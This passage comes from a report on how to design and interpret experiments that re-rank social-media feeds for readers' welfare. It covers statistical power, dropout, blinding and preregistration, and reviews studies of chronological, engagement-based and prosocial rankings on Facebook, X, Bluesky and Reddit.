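| Effect to detect | People per group | With a baseline measure correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 392 | 200 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 3,200 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 8,900 |

The figures in the last column apply when the tester also measures the outcome before the feeds change. If the two measurements correlate at r, adjusting for the first multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², which is 0.51 when r is 0.7. A news quiz needs new questions each time, so its correlation may be nearer 0.5, which would reduce the sample size by only a quarter.

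Cunningham and colleagues find that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes, such as well-being and polarisation, by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. A test with 392 people per group has only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. Its estimate would have to be at least 0.14 SD to be significant, nearly three times the true effect, so small tests miss most effects of this size and exaggerate those they detect.

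A test needs even more people if it changes only part of what they read. Suppose a feed improves an outcome by 0.05 SD when people use it for all their reading, but half of that reading is on a phone, which the browser extension can't reach. If the effect halves to 0.025 SD, the test needs about 25,100 people per group instead of 6,300.

### Duration and dropout

The usual launch test of one or two weeks is too short to evaluate a feed ranked for readers' welfare, as the YouTube and Facebook reversals described earlier show. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a ranking change. Higley and colleagues found little or no published research on how long a change in recommendations takes to have its effect, or how long the effect lasts.

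A long test needs a control group throughout, because the news changes. In the POPROX experiment, the control group's newsletters moved closer to the Associated Press's balance of domestic and world news over the five weeks, although nobody had changed how they were ranked. Researchers who compared only before and after would have attributed such a change to the new feed.

Longer tests lose more participants. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. At that rate, a test that needs 3,200 final survey responses in each of two groups has to start with about 29,000 installations.

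Dropout can bias the result if the feeds cause different people to leave. Suppose a welfare feed has no effect on mood, but its unhappiest 2% of readers quit while their counterparts in the other group stay. The average mood of its remaining readers will be about 0.05 SD higher, as large as a typical real effect. Comparing the dropout rates helps, but different kinds of people can leave each group even when the rates are equal.

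The best protection is to keep surveying people after they stop using the feed, and to analyse everyone as part of the group they were assigned to. Excluding people is safer if the decision depends only on what they did before the feeds changed. Stray and colleagues kept everyone on their ordinary ranking for at least the first 14 days, so the new feeds can't have caused anyone to remove the extension in the first week.

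### Blinding and preregistration

If readers know they have the "healthy" feed, they may report feeling better because they expect to. Both groups should therefore install the same software, get the same instructions and wait equally long for the page to load. Piccardi and colleagues recommend running the full re-ranking for the control group too and then discarding the new order. In their own experiment on X, the first page took about three seconds longer to load, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned noticing the delay.

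Blinding is harder when one feed inserts posts from unfamiliar accounts. The tester can ask participants at the end which feed they think they had. If most guess correctly, differences in reported mood are less trustworthy than differences in quiz scores or return visits.

Measuring many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If a feed has no effect on any of ten unrelated outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by setting stricter thresholds. It orders the p-values (the probabilities of getting results at least as extreme if the feeds did not differ) from smallest to largest. With ten outcomes, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) used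 this correction to compare five recommenders in pairs. Choosing one or two main outcomes in advance loses less statistical power than correcting for ten.

In a preregistration, the tester publishes the planned outcome measures, sample size and analysis before seeing the results. The plan can still change, but because it is public, readers can see the change and judge the reason for it. Stray and colleagues, for example, had planned to report engagement per post seen, but a software fault made their Facebook view counts unreliable, so they reported total engagement actions instead. A good plan also names a substitute for any measure that might fail.

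### When a test finds no effect

"No significant difference" can mean that the feeds have nearly the same effect or that the test was too small to tell. The tester can distinguish these by comparing the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, with the smallest effect worth caring about. Leaving Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (SD), so a team might decide that a new ranking should improve it by at least 0.05 SD. The table shows three invented results.

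| People per group | Estimate (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 | The effect could be harmful, worthwhile or zero |
| 8,500 | 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Any benefit is too small to matter |
| 19,200 | 0.025 | 0.005 to 0.045 | There is a benefit, but it is too small to matter |

The first two tests have the same estimate, and neither is statistically significant, but only the second answers the question. Ruling out an effect takes more people than detecting one. If the true effect is zero, a test needs about 8,400 people per group to have an 80% chance that the whole interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05 SD.

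The smallest effect that would justify a change in ranking depends on the change's drawbacks. A team might accept a gain of 0.02 SD from a change that has no drawbacks and reaches millions of people, but require a larger gain from one that loses a tenth of its readers. Even a precise null result does not capture any effect of publishers adapting to the new ranking.

### A specimen protocol

This plan is for an invented news app with several hundred thousand regular readers. The test has two main outcomes, so the sample size calculation uses a stricter 2.5% significance level, which raises the 15.7 in the formula to 19.0. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD with a baseline correlation of 0.5, the test needs about 5,700 final answers per group. If 40% of participants finish, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge after the first week, each group needs about 14,300 people at enrollment.

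| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Do readers fare better when predicted welfare gets half the weight in the ranking? |
| Feeds | Engagement feed: λ = 0. Welfare feed: λ = 0.5. Both use the same stories, clickbait penalties, fixed prediction models, page design and loading time. |
| Check before launch | Apply both rankings to a week of past stories. Continue only if the typical reader's top ten would differ by at least three stories. |
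| Participants | Adults who use the app at least three days a week and consent. Randomly assign 14,300 to each feed, on all their devices. |
| Timing | Two weeks on the current feed, then twelve weeks on the assigned feed. Keep both groups for nine more months to track return visits. |
| Main outcomes | News knowledge, from a quiz with equal numbers of questions from each feed's stories and from an outside list of major events. Negative affect, from daily questions about sadness, anger and anxiety in the last two weeks. Measure both before the feeds change and in weeks 11 and 12. |
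| Engagement | Days of use per reader, articles opened and reading time. |
| Smallest worthwhile effect | 0.05 SD on either main outcome. |
| Minimum level | The 95% confidence intervals must rule out a worsening of 0.05 SD or more on both main outcomes. |
| Weights | Knowledge 60%, negative affect 40%. Also report the combined score with knowledge at every weight from 20% to 80%. |
| Blinding | Tell readers that the app is comparing two feeds, but not how they differ. Label the groups 1 and 2 until the analysis code is final. |
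| Dropout | Pay everyone for the final survey, including people who have stopped using the app. Analyse them in their original groups, and report how different the missing readers would have to be to reverse the result. |
| Verdict | **Better:** at least one main outcome improves significantly after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, and both meet the minimum level. **No worthwhile difference:** both confidence intervals lie between −0.05 and 0.05 SD. **Worse:** at least one outcome worsens significantly and neither improves. **Mixed or inconclusive:** anything else. |
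| Publication | Register the plan and analysis code before the feeds change. Publish the results whatever they are, and list every departure from the plan. |

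## Engagement-ranked feeds against chronological ones: the results

Much of the evidence on engagement ranking comes from experiments that replaced it with a chronological feed. Because that change also removes recommended accounts and many quality penalties, these experiments are a poor test of ranking for readers' welfare. They are more useful for judging a policy some lawmakers favour, helping people leave the ranking system altogether.

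### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election campaign, academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feeds to chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) found that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active on them. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs.

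The researchers detected no change in polarisation or political attitudes when they removed the algorithm from people who were already using it. This finding is too narrow to support the inference, drawn by many commentators, that feed algorithms have little political influence. It is also weak evidence about readers' welfare, since people can feel better or worse without changing their politics.

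After the election, while this experiment was running, Facebook temporarily changed the default feed's algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, showed that these measures reduced misinformation, and they criticised the original study for not taking this into account. The chronological feed was therefore compared with an algorithmic feed that contained less misinformation than usual, and in an ordinary month the difference in untrustworthy content might have been smaller.

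### Twitter's holdout and an audit of its news

Twitter kept a random 1% of its users on chronological timelines after it introduced ranking in 2016. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study that compared this group with other users. That study found that ranking amplified political content, especially from right-wing sources, but did not amplify the far left or far right.

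A holdout of this kind is random, lasts for years and includes people who would never volunteer for a study. But this comparison measured what appeared in people's timelines, not what they believed or how they felt. The holdout users also read posts by people who had learned what did well in the ranked timeline, so ranking still influenced their feeds.

In late 2023, Wang and colleagues ran an experiment with 243 people who installed a browser extension. For the first week, the extension only recorded what they saw. In the second week, it restricted each person at random to either the algorithmic or the chronological timeline, and in the third week it switched them to the other one. The researchers could therefore compare each person's results under both timelines, which allows more precise estimates from a small sample.

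Before the experiment, they predicted that the algorithm would show people less news, and that this news would be more extreme, less reliable and closer to their own politics. As predicted, the algorithmic timeline contained less news, but its sources were less extreme and less aligned with the reader's politics. They were also slightly more reliable, though this difference was marginal. Earlier audits using artificial accounts had found that Twitter's ranking slightly favoured low-quality news sources, so the result on reliability is far from settled.

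Participants' opinions of the platform and its news barely changed, even though their timelines changed a lot. One week is little time for opinions to change. The design also depends on the second week not affecting the third, but someone who follows a new account while using the algorithmic timeline will keep seeing its posts on the chronological one.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that this carryover matters. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov and asked which feed each person already used. About three quarters were on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid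 them $2.50 for sticking to it and completing the final survey.

This created two experiments. Some of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed and finished the study switched the algorithm on, and some of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed switched it off. The table shows how each switch changed the outcomes, in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their original feed.

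| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, as reported by users | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant. People who switched it on gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these changes. The reported p-value implies a range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 for the second political views figure, which would be about −0.12 if switching off had the opposite effect.

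The researchers attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. The algorithm shows readers posts from political activists they don't know, and some readers follow those accounts. They still see posts from those accounts after switching to the chronological feed. After the experiment, 11.7% of people who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The first group's chronological feeds by then also contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts.

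This would explain why the 2020 Meta experiment had no political effects, as the algorithm had already shaped whom people followed. It might also help explain why leaving Facebook altogether reduced polarisation in 2018, since people who leave stop seeing the accounts they follow.

Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithmic one. They were older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. The political effects also came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

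#### Less news and more activists

At the start and end of the study, some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see on each feed.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |

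X's algorithm showed people slightly more political content than the chronological feed did, but less than half as much from news organisations. It cut posts from both liberal and conservative outlets by more than half. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one, so the algorithm favoured posts that engaged people.

Replacing reporters with activists in a feed may well leave readers worse informed, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test people's knowledge of the news. To judge whether a shift towards conservative opinions raises or lowers readers' welfare, researchers would need to show whether the new opinions rest on more accurate beliefs than the old ones or less accurate ones.

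#### What the study says about well-being

Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being, but the estimate is more precise for people who switched the algorithm off. Their published estimate and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 0.03 SD to a worsening of about 0.05 SD, so seven weeks on a chronological feed is unlikely to improve existing users' well-being by even 0.05 SD. For people who switched the algorithm on, the interval runs from an improvement of 0.04 SD to a worsening of 0.10 SD, which includes harm as large as the benefit people got from leaving Facebook for four weeks.

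Changes in ranking rarely affect broad measures such as life satisfaction, so even the more precise result doesn't rule out an effect on everyday anger or anxiety. The results also come from X in 2023, and the company has changed its ranking weights several times since.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Researchers who study X can't see everything its algorithm does. William Brady, who studies management and organisations at Northwestern University, and his colleagues avoided this problem by building their own feeds on Bluesky. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment. The team recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and gave each of them one of three feeds at random for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

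- The engagement feed favoured posts that the system predicted would get the most engagement, as the feeds on X and Meta's platforms do.
- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first and served as the control.
- The "diversified extremity" feed reduced the prominence of extreme users and of people who post very often.

The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), published by the university's business school, reports that the engagement feed had 57.3% more political posts after the election, so the higher figure may apply mainly to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feeds had the same mix, political posts would have made up well over a third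 of the engagement feed.

More political content during an election isn't necessarily bad for readers. The stronger evidence of harm is that users of the engagement feed overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. A feed can create this false belief without showing any false stories, because a small number of extreme users can look like a typical sample.

Users of the engagement feed were also less accurate about whether others found toxic posts acceptable, but the university's two accounts give opposite directions for the error. Kellogg Insight reports that people thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. In Northwestern University's press release, Brady says they "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts". Both accounts call the finding surprising, which fits Kellogg Insight's version better, since the obvious prediction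 is that seeing more toxic posts makes them seem more acceptable.

#### Did the third feed avoid a trade-off?

People with the diversified feed saw less outrage and toxicity than people with the engagement feed. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more. Brady concludes that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping users may be overstated.

This is encouraging for anyone building a welfare feed, but neither account gives the size of the difference in enjoyment, which appeared only after the election. For enjoyment, both compare the diversified feed only with the engagement feed, so they don't show that it was more enjoyable than a simple chronological one. Bluesky's users also lean left, and many may have wanted less politics after that election.

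The engagement feed also did not significantly increase posting, liking or sharing, the forms of engagement the researchers measured. On X, by contrast, switching to the algorithmic feed made people use the platform more. If the Bluesky feed was less engaging than a commercial one, replacing it would reduce engagement only a little. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what engagement ranking does to a feed's content than of how much engagement a platform would lose by giving it up.

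It is also unclear what the third feed changed. According to Kellogg Insight, it reduced the influence of certain accounts without judging the content of their posts. According to Northwestern University, it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive dialogue more likely. A platform that wants to copy the feed needs to know which description is right, because limiting very active accounts is much easier than rating every post for toxicity.

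### The reports about ragebait on X

In August 2026, several outlets reported that X, whether deliberately or accidentally, feeds people posts that make them angry. Gault (2026) wrote in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that the algorithm learns what people hate and shows them more of it. The reports were based on the study by Epstein and colleagues of how poorly the posts X promotes match its users' values.

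Their data support a narrower claim, because the researchers labelled posts for values such as tradition and caring but did not measure whether the posts made anyone angry. X promoted posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. The mismatch between the values X promoted and users' own values was greater for Democrats.

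The proposed explanation is a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts. But Epstein and colleagues recorded people's actions for only 24 hours after collecting their feeds, so they could not observe whether replies changed what people saw later. They call for an experiment to test this.

A simpler explanation doesn't require a loop. Posts that were popular across X matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so an algorithm that promotes popular posts to everyone would suit Democrats less, even if they never replied to anything. Epstein told Gault that the difference might come from X having more right-wing content, or from Democrats engaging more often with posts they disagree with, and declined to speculate further.

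Most of the actions recorded in the study were likes and reposts, which fitted people's values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), part of the study's publicity, goes beyond the results when it states that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with.

A direct test would ask a random group of users to stop replying for a month to posts they dislike, and compare their feeds with everyone else's. X could run a better test by lowering the weight its ranking algorithm gives to predicted replies for a random group of users.

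### How a feed can be angrier and still contain less junk

The findings on quality seem to conflict. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking put more angry posts in users' feeds, and the Bluesky experiment found more outrage in engagement-ranked feeds. Yet the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram contained less untrustworthy content than chronological ones, and Wang and colleagues found slightly more reliable news in Twitter's algorithmic timeline.

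Both can be true because a production feed combines engagement predictions with quality penalties. The predictions favour angry posts, while the penalties push down unreliable sources whether their posts are angry or calm. In this invented example, 100 recent posts compete for 40 places:

| Kind of post | Number | Engagement score | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, unreliable source | 4 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
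| Angry, reliable source | 16 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Calm, unreliable source | 6 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Calm, reliable source | 74 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The penalty divides the score of any unreliable source by three. If the chronological feed shows a typical sample of the 100 posts, the three possible feeds look like this:

| Feed | Angry posts | Posts from unreliable sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 20% | 10% |
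| Engagement, no penalty | 50% | 25% |
| Engagement with penalty | 40% | 0% |

With the quality penalty, the engagement feed has twice as much anger as the chronological feed but no unreliable sources. Without the penalty, the engagement feed is worse on both measures. The finding that algorithmic feeds contain less unreliable content therefore depends on how strict the platform's filters were at the time, so Facebook's emergency measures matter a great deal when interpreting the 2020 results. The finding supports quality penalties but provides little evidence about engagement ranking itself.

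Ranked feeds may also contain less junk news because they contain less news of any kind. Suppose that on both of X's feeds, 5% of posts from news organisations are unreliable. With the shares of news that Gauthier and colleagues measured, these unreliable posts would make up 1.3% of the chronological feed but only 0.6% of the algorithmic one. A tester should therefore report unreliable posts both as a share of the whole feed and as a share of the news in it.

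Ratings of news outlets also don't cover most activists and entertainers, so when an algorithm replaces a mediocre newspaper with an activist who makes false claims, the average outlet rating goes up even though the feed becomes less accurate. None of these studies checked enough individual posts to show how often this happens.

### Australia's proposal and Instagram's reply

In September 2026, Australia was consulting on a law that would make it easier to avoid algorithmic feeds. Accounts of the proposal differ. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft Digital Duty of Care bill that would force platforms to prompt users to turn ranking off. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a chronological default, with algorithmic ranking only for people who choose it.

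The difference could determine how much the law achieves. Instagram's option to hide like counts showed that far more people use a setting when it is the default. A prompt would probably have more effect than an option people must find themselves but less than a default, depending on its wording and how often it appeared.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply. He said such a feed gets "overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". Constantin replies that lawmakers regard time spent on the platform as the harm, so they want engagement to fall. This answers Mosseri's point about engagement but not the one about satisfaction, because people are worse off if the law makes them enjoy a service less and gives them nothing in return.

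The experiments support Mosseri's claim that use falls, but they don't confirm the size of the drop. His claim about satisfaction has less independent support. Wang and colleagues saw little change in people's opinions of Twitter, and Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being when people switched X's algorithm off. Neither study tested Instagram, where people may care more about seeing their friends' photographs than the newest posts. Meta could settle much of this by publishing the satisfaction scores of users it had randomly assigned to each feed. Scores from people who chose the chronological feed would be less useful, because those people may already have been dissatisfied.

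On X, news organisations' share of posts was more than twice as high in the chronological feed as in the engagement-ranked one. Despite his complaint about publishers, readers who want to keep up with events might consider this an improvement, even if people looking for holiday pictures would not.

#### What people say they prefer

In a September 2026 YouGov poll of Americans, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% said they preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones.

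The poll can't show why heavy users differ. They may use social media more because they like the algorithm, or they may have got used to it. Either way, the result helps explain why platforms and the public describe the same feeds so differently. A company that studies its usage data mostly sees the preferences of the people who like its algorithm best. Suppose the heaviest users are a fifth of the people polled and account for 70% of the time spent. The chronological feed leads by 20 percentage points when each person counts equally, but by less than 4 when each hour does.

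People's opinions about types of feed are also less informative than their opinions about particular posts. Many people have never used a chronological feed for long, and Epstein and colleagues found that X users underestimated how poorly the algorithm's choices matched their values. Someone might choose "chronological" in a poll because it sounds fairer, but dislike scrolling past 30 posts from the same shop.

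#### What a law would change that experiments don't

The Australian proposal would affect new and existing users differently. The X experiment suggests that turning the algorithm off would barely change existing users' political views in the first two months, because they would keep the accounts it had led them to follow. People who join with a chronological default might never follow those accounts. The best evidence on these new users comes from the group that switched X's algorithm on, but that group consisted of experienced users who had deliberately avoided it.

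A law would also change everyone's feed at once. In the experiments, only a small share of each platform's users got a different feed (1% in Twitter's holdout), so publishers, brands and activists kept writing for the usual one. If most Australians moved to chronological feeds, accounts that post 50 times a day would gain attention, and others might post more to keep up. But Constantin argues that Instagram's ranking led professional accounts to post so much. If so, they might eventually post less. Experiments on individual users can't show which would happen. Australia could learn more by introducing the change in some cities a few months before others and comparing what people read, what they know and how they feel. However, accounts with a national audience would have little reason to adapt until the change reached most of the country.

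## Feeds re-ranked for other aims: the results

Unlike a chronological feed, a welfare feed would still rank posts, but it would change what the ranking favours. Several research teams have tested changes of this kind. Most wanted to reduce polarisation, meaning hostility between supporters of rival parties, and also measured knowledge, mood and engagement. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about polarisation than about readers' welfare, but they include the closest tests so far of giving people more reliable news or fewer hostile posts.

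### Five new feeds on three platforms

The largest experiment is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the source of several feed designs described earlier. Academic teams proposed new rankings, judges chose three, and Stray and colleagues added two of their own. The five feeds ran on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, around the US presidential election. Each new ranking went to 1,300 to 1,450 people, while a control group of about 2,700 kept the platforms' own ranking.

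Most of the $400,000 recruitment budget went to finding participants. More than 255,000 screening surveys led to 17,095 installations of the browser extension, and only 9,386 of the people who installed it entered the analysis. The researchers suspect that many people removed the extension right away because they were confused about when they would be paid. In the week before the election, 5,700 people answered a follow-up survey. The last survey, in January, drew about a third of the maximum of 12,000 answers that the plan had allowed for.

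People in the new feeds' groups were about as likely to answer a follow-up survey as people in the control group. There was also no sign that the groups lost different kinds of people, judging by traits such as party, income and earlier social media use. Dropout therefore probably biased the results little, but it made them less precise. This table shows the average effects, with confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

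| Outcome | Effect of the new feeds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | −0.027 SD | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Reported experience | −0.038 SD | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Well-being | −0.003 SD | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 SD | −0.114 to 0.066 |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day | −0.62 to −0.11 |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day | 0.17 to 0.47 |
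| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day | −0.34 to −0.05 |

The polarisation index compares how warmly people feel towards each party's supporters and how comfortable they are having friends from each. On a 100-point scale, people had rated their own side about 40 points higher than the other, and the new feeds narrowed that gap by about 1.5 points. American polarisation has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so a reduction of this size would undo roughly two and a half years of it.

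That result is less certain than the comparison suggests. The 1.5-point change is significant only at the 10% level, although the change in the full index is significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment's public registration, Beknazar-Yuzbashev's *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), lists polarisation fourth among its primary outcomes, after mental health and two measures of attitudes to political violence. After a Holm–Bonferroni correction for the ten planned outcomes, the fall in polarisation would no longer be significant, but the fall in reported experience would be. However, polarisation fell at least slightly with all five feeds, which would be unlikely if none of them had any effect.

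The result for well-being is precise enough to rule out an average change of 0.05 SD in either direction. But the survey asked whether people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives, not whether they had felt angry or sad. The only question about negative feelings appeared in the feeds and asked whether reading the platform that day made people feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". It got 2,297 answers over the whole experiment, too few to detect anything but a large change.

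#### How much of people's reading changed

The extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes of use a day across the three platforms. Just over half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so for many of them the new feeds covered less than a tenth of what they saw. Stray and colleagues argue that a platform using these rankings on every device would probably reduce polarisation by more than the experiment did. The same reasoning applies to the side effects, so people's experience might also get worse by more than 0.038 SD.

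#### The puzzling increase on X

People had been spending about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the changes in active time amount to roughly −7%, +11% and −11%. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current ranking does not always maximise use. The increase on X came from its regular users, and disappeared when the researchers left out everyone who had been using X for more than five minutes a week.

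The averages published for all five feeds may cover only two of them, because they are almost identical to the supplement's figures for the two feeds that promoted "bridging" posts. If so, the average increase on X across all five feeds was less than half the headline figure. A simple average of the five separate results would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The separate results are safer to use. Bold marks effects significant at the 5% level.

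| Feed | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Knowledge (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds reliable news | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.089 | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Promotes bridging posts, demotes toxic ones | **−0.042** | −0.016 | −0.028 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Promotes bridging posts only | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.041 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
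| Challenges stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | −0.019 | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Favours posts both parties would value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.019 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |

On X, engagement was a poor guide to how people rated their experience. The feed that challenged stereotypes raised likes, shares and other recorded actions by about 39%, but its users reported a worse experience. The feed chosen to appeal to both parties cut those actions by 24% and active time by 17%, but reported experience hardly changed.

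### More reliable news, worse experience

The feed that added news, the only one of the five designed to increase knowledge, is the closest test of whether better news makes a feed less pleasant. Its users became less polarised but reported a worse experience, and they did no better on the news quiz. Their estimated score was 0.089 SD lower than the control group's (interval −0.22 to +0.04), so the feed is unlikely to have raised scores by even 0.05 SD.

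This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to inform people by adding news to their feeds, but there are three reasons people might have learned more than the quiz shows.

The quiz covered the best-known stories. For each survey, the researchers took five political headlines from the top stories on Google News and altered some to make them false. One true headline concerned the shooting at Donald Trump's rally in Pennsylvania, which few Americans could have missed. The feed, however, matched news to each person's interests, so someone who learned about a new farming subsidy or a local flood would not have scored higher on the quiz.

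Added news was also a small part of the feed, at most 15%. If people spent equal time on every post, that would be at most about 1.3 of the 8.5 minutes a day.

Most of the follow-up answers came from the week before the election. By then, the feed had been adding news on X and Reddit for about three and a half weeks, but on Facebook for only one or two weeks. The program that collected new Facebook posts also stopped working around that time.

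The supplement also reports that, across all five feeds, people who were not Democrats scored 0.15 SD lower on the quiz than they would have with their usual feeds, while Democrats' scores did not change significantly. However, each survey used new headlines, which may have been easier for one party than the other. The survey model, as Stray and colleagues describe it, allows for a single trend over time that both parties share, so a change in the quiz's difficulty for one party could appear as an effect of the feeds.

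#### What "worse experience" means

The experience index comes from four questions about the past two weeks, asked separately for each platform. They asked whether people had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world.

Added news could affect the answers to these questions in very different ways. Someone who sees a report on a massacre may answer yes to the last two because the news is bad, even if they are glad to know about it. Someone else may answer no to the question about connection because their friends' posts have moved down the page, which is a more obvious loss. The original plan treated connections and experiences as separate outcomes, but the researchers combined them because the questions came from the same survey. Publishing the effect on each question would show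 whether people had lost something they valued or had merely noticed more bad news.

Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news causes negative emotions, that people dislike being contradicted, and that posts from unfamiliar accounts may crowd out ones they value. The last explanation isn't enough by itself. The feed that favoured posts for both parties also replaced political posts with ones from accounts people didn't follow, and its users' experience barely changed. The posts' subject or style probably mattered more than who sent them.

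### Demoting hostile posts

The feed that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation by almost as much as adding news did, without a significant loss of reported experience. It reordered posts without adding or removing any. The effect on experience was −0.016 SD, with an interval from −0.053 to +0.021, so a modest loss is possible. By a rough calculation from the published figures, reported experience was 0.05 SD better than with the news feed, give or take 0.04.

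A team that mainly wants less hostility would therefore do better to reorder posts than to insert news. But reordering adds no news, so a team may still have to insert some if it wants people to be better informed.

This feed also did not reproduce the harm found in the six-week experiment described earlier, in which hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD. The feed's effect on well-being was 0.003 SD, and the interval excludes a loss of more than about 0.05. Moving a friend's angry post down the page may do less harm than hiding it, because people who keep scrolling can still find it. But the two experiments used different questionnaires, and a question about waking up rested may miss changes that a list of depressive symptoms would detect.

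#### Anger while reading

A shorter experiment on X provides better evidence about negative feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported it in a 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, and *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed ten days with a browser extension that left their feeds unchanged for the first three days.

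A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. About a third of the posts people saw were political, and a third of those were hostile, or 10.6% of all posts.

One part of the experiment moved these posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team avoided removing posts over concerns about censorship. The other part raised exposure by 23% by inserting hostile posts from other participants' feeds that agreed with the reader's politics. Every outcome in the table is on a scale from 0 to 100.

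| Outcome | Hostile posts demoted | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while reading | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while reading | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but feelings of calm and excitement didn't change. Five points is a small difference in anger on a scale where 0 meant "none at all" and 25 meant "a little".

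Removing nearly all hostile posts and adding a quarter more had effects of the same size, probably because of when the researchers surveyed people. A short survey appeared in the feed just below the place where the extension had demoted or inserted a hostile post, so both parts of the experiment compared people who had just seen such a post with people who mostly hadn't. The results show how one hostile post affects someone's mood for a moment, but not how a calmer feed affects it over a week.

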